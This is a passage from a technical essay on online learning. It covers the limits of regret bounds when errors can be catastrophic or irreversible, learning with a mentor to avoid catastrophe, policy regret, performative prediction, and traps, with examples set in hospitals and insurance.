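This regret grows only logarithmically, like that of follow-the-leader on curved losses. But the chance that the plant survives all 1000 days is

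$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdots\tfrac{1000}{1001}=\tfrac1{1001}.$$

Regret bounds allow for errors like these because a learner that starts with no information has to make some. Suppose there are two fixed predictors. In the first round, the adversary gives a loss of $M$ only to the one the learner is more likely to follow, and all later losses are zero. Every learner then has an expected regret of at least $M/2$.

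The earlier bounds control this by assuming a limit on the size of a loss or its slope. If losses can be as high as $M$, the bound for exponential weights becomes $M\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With ten models and 1000 patients, increasing $M$ from 1 to 10,000 raises the bound from 34 to 340,000. The regret per round still tends to zero, but guaranteeing any given level takes $M^2$, or 100 million, times as many rounds.

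### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. In each round, the agent observes an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, the agent's shortfall is

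$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The goal is for the expected shortfall itself, not just the shortfall per round, to tend to zero as $T$ grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also tend to zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one learns only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

An agent with a mentor must also be able to apply the mentor's answers to cases it did not ask about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalization, which means that taking the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$ instead of the mentor's action for $x$ changes the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs.

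Even then, they prove that the worst-case expected shortfall tends to 1 for any agent whose queries become rare. In the proof, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the adversary divides this interval into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so the agent learns nothing about the next section by asking about this one.

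With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, an agent that asks the mentor 1000 times leaves at least 9000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 75,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. The algorithm has two parts:

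- It runs exponential weights on a finite set of candidate policies. It asks for help at random in a small share of rounds and updates the weights on the answers. This limits the number of errors.
- Before acting, it looks for a similar input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none within a set distance, it asks. This limits the danger of each error.

For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the expected shortfall is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class and the inputs. Over a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000 in one dimension, and 0.52 and 720,000 in ten. Halving the shortfall in ten dimensions would take about two million times as many rounds. An X-ray has far more than ten dimensions, so the result shows that safe learning is possible in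 principle but is far from a usable method.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent can cause one too and still have almost no shortfall. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to pursue an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Losses that depend on earlier choices

Suppose a hospital's software chooses each day between an early and a late rule for discharging patients. The early rule sends patients home too soon, and they return the next day so ill that both rules have a loss of 1 that day. After a day under the late rule, both rules have a loss of 0.

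Software that follows the early rule for 1000 days has a total loss of 999. The late rule would have had the same loss on the days that actually occurred, so the regret is zero. But the software's choices affect later days, and if it had followed the late rule throughout, it would have lost nothing. Exponential weights also has zero regret but loses about 500, because the two rules have equal losses every day and their weights never change.

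An adaptive adversary can cause this because each loss may depend on earlier choices. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed choice on the losses that this choice would itself have produced:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b_1,\ldots,b_t)\right]-\min_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b,\ldots,b).$$

Ordinary regret uses $f_t(b_1,\ldots,b_{t-1},b)$ in the second sum. In the example, always using the early rule has a policy regret of 999.

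Policy regret is controllable if the adversary's memory is limited, so that each loss depends only on the current choice and the last $m$ choices. The learner can then divide the run into batches of $\tau$ rounds and keep the same choice throughout each batch. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still reflect the previous choice, so the average loss over the batch mostly shows what the current choice leads to. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

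$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. When $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. For the two discharge rules over a million days, a standard bandit algorithm would use batches of about 47 days. Its policy regret would be at most about 43,000, or 0.043 per day, compared with a bound of about 3100 for its ordinary regret.

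Other limits on the adversary can work. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything, provided the total effect of past choices on the losses is at most of order $\sqrt T$. This limit suits an environment that drifts in response to the learner, but not the discharge example, where a single choice completely changes the next day's loss.

Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a game in which the two conflict. A player earns ½ for repeating the action of the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever the last two actions differed. Always repeating one action earns about 500 in 1000 rounds, which is as much as any fixed action can earn, so policy regret is low. But switching in any single round would have earned 1 instead of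 ½, so ordinary regret is about 500. Constant switching nearly eliminates ordinary regret, but the player earns almost nothing because every action then earns 0.

The same paper shows that this conflict disappears when two players each pursue their own interests with low-regret algorithms that change their choices only gradually. Both players then also have low policy regret. Patients or customers who adapt slowly to a hospital's or insurer's software may be more like these players than like a malicious adversary.

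### Predictions that change the data

Predictions can also affect the data we score them on. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

In performative prediction, deploying a model $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. The model is stable if no other model has lower risk on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. It is optimal if no other model $\theta'$ would have lower risk on $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ than $\theta$ has on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Farina and Perdomo prove that any low-regret learner leads to stability, without assuming anything about how the population responds. If the developer draws one of the learner's $T$ models at random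 for each prediction, no single model does better on the resulting data by more than the regret per round.

Ordinary regret measures stability, while policy regret measures optimality, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that in the two-environment example the prediction is self-fulfilling, so that playing $b$ makes the environment A with probability $(1+b)/2$. The best response to the resulting mixture is $b$ itself, so every choice is stable. If a learner always plays 0, the two environments are equally likely and its total loss over 1000 rounds is 500. Its expected ordinary regret is only 0.5, even though always playing 1 would have led to no loss.

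Even low policy regret does not rule out harm here, because the loss measures only accuracy and not whether a prediction did any good. Follow-the-leader starts at 0 and moves to 1 or $-1$ after the first outcome. Every later outcome then matches that prediction, so the learner's total loss is 0.5 either way. If $-1$ means that a patient deteriorates, and the forecast comes true perhaps because doctors give up on patients with a poor one, there is an even chance that the software predicts deterioration for every patient after the first and is right each time. In the schools, a warning that leads to successful help counts as an error.

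Most real data also change for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round $t$ as a mixture

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_tP_t,$$

where $P_t$ does not depend on the model. They compare the learner with a sequence of models, each stable or optimal for its own round, as dynamic regret does.

Retraining on the latest data can be helped to settle by including a large share of data from an outside population, whose outcomes don't depend on the predictions. Suppose a prediction $b$ leads to an average outcome of $1.5b$. Each retraining then multiplies the prediction by 1.5, so a positive prediction grows without limit. If half the data instead come from an outside population with a constant average of 1, the next prediction is $0.75b+0.5$, and repeated retraining settles at 2. But when the outside population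 changes, the stable prediction moves too, and the bound on the retrained model's shortfall grows with the total distance the stable prediction moves.

Lee and Zrnic also bound the shortfall against the optimal models, for a method that slightly varies the deployed model to learn how the data change in response. This bound requires the risk to be convex when the data's response to the model is included. In the self-fulfilling example, that risk is $(1-b^2)/2$, which is highest at $b=0$ and falls on both sides, so it is not convex and the bound does not apply.

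A developer who can deploy a predictor only once cannot learn from how others respond to it. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, model this case as a game in which the developer publishes a predictor and someone else then reacts to it. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its color. Drivers who add safety features lower both the predicted and the actual risk, while those who choose a different color may lower only the predicted risk.

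One precaution is to predict only from the causes of the outcome. Another is to also use effects of the outcome that nobody can manipulate, along with the other causes of those effects. Kühne and colleagues call this set the stable blanket. They prove that it performs at least as well as the causes alone against an opponent that tries to maximize the developer's risk, and against one that tries to shift the average prediction subject to a penalty.

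One test of the idea used a light tunnel with sensors, where an opponent could alter some readings to lower the average prediction. The opponent strongly influenced only the predictor that used every variable, which also had the largest error when the opponent had many options. The published causal diagram of the tunnel appeared to be incomplete, and a method that chose variables from the data alone predicted better than one that relied on the diagram. In a hospital, the causal relationships would probably be even less certain.

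### Traps

The limits on memory exclude the most dangerous kind of reaction. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. In their proof, the adversary picks an action that the learner might choose first. If the learner chooses it, every later loss is 1, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every later loss is 0. With two actions, the adversary can pick the more likely one, so the policy regret over 1000 rounds is about 500 or more, even though the ordinary regret is zero.

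*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trying either action is therefore unsafe, but so is ignoring one, since it might be the one that leads to high reward. The AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy uses the word "trap" for a state that an agent cannot leave.

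Most regret bounds for agents rule out traps by assuming that every state is reachable from every other, or that someone regularly resets the agent. Another approach is to give the agent a policy known to be safe. Some researchers instead score the agent only on how well it acts in the states it reaches, but an agent in a trap where all actions are equally bad then gets a perfect score.

In a 2019 paper that Plaut and colleagues summarize, Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent's average reward approaches the optimum as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The agent can therefore outperform its mentor, which is plausible because it can safely try any action it has seen the mentor take in the same state. The analysis assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment,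 and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The agent must also update the hypotheses' probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is usually infeasible in complex environments.

The 2025 paper allows infinitely many states but guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and then follow their own paths. The agent's shortfall is the mentor's expected total reward along the mentor's path minus the agent's expected total reward along the agent's path.

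The proof separates the reward lost by reaching worse states from the reward lost by taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, almost all of the loss comes from being in a worse state. One wrong action can reduce the reward in every later round, so the chance of such an error over the whole run must become small. The earlier algorithm for avoiding catastrophe ensures this. If its total shortfall, measured as a sum of payoffs, is at most $\delta$, the shortfall in reward is at most $(T+1)\delta$. Since $\delta$ tends to zero, so does the shortfall in reward per round.

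Both the lost reward and the number of queries are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, leaving out the same kinds of factors as before. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, each is about 530,000. The algorithm must also measure perfectly how far a new state is from earlier ones, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an unsolved problem. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the need for queries.

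### Was regret meant for fatal errors?

A defender of regret could reply that these objections concern applications it was never meant for. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves leave "safety-critical applications where even a tiny mistake is fatal" to the worst-case objective, and recommend regret where an occasional avoidable loss is acceptable.

This is a fair defense of the measure, but it assumes that developers know in advance which errors would be fatal. A worst-case objective doesn't solve the problem either. In "Heaven or Hell", either action could lead to Hell, so both have the same worst case and the objective gives no reason to prefer one. Whichever objective it uses, the agent needs information it cannot safely get by experiment. Once a mentor or earlier testing has identified a set of safe actions, regret is a reasonable measure of how well the agent learns to choose among them.
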